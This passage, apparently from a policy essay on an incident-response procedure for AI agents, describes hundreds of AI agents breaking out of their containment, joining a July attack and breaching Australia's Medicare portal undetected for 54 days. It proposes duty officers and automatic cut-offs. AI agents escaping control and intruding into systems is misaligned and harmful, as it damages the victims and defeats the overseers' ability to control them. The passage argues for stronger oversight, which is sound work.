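- **Hour 24.** Developers may reconnect once they have searched their logs and told the duty officer what they found.

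In July this would probably have come too late to stop most of the attack, which ended on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion sometime that week. If it had called that Monday, OpenAI would have cut off its agents within the hour and perhaps identified the ones responsible by Tuesday. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, so the call would have kept hundreds of agents that were known to break out from reaching anyone else for about a week.

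The procedure would not have helped during the first 54 days of the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, because nobody had noticed the breach and so nobody would have made the call that starts the response. Only alarms like those OpenAI has since added can catch such a breach sooner, ideally by cutting the agent's connection automatically. Once OpenAI's staff found the breach on 12 August, a duty officer with a counterpart in Canberra could have told the Australian government that day, 38 days before the news reached the prime minister's office.
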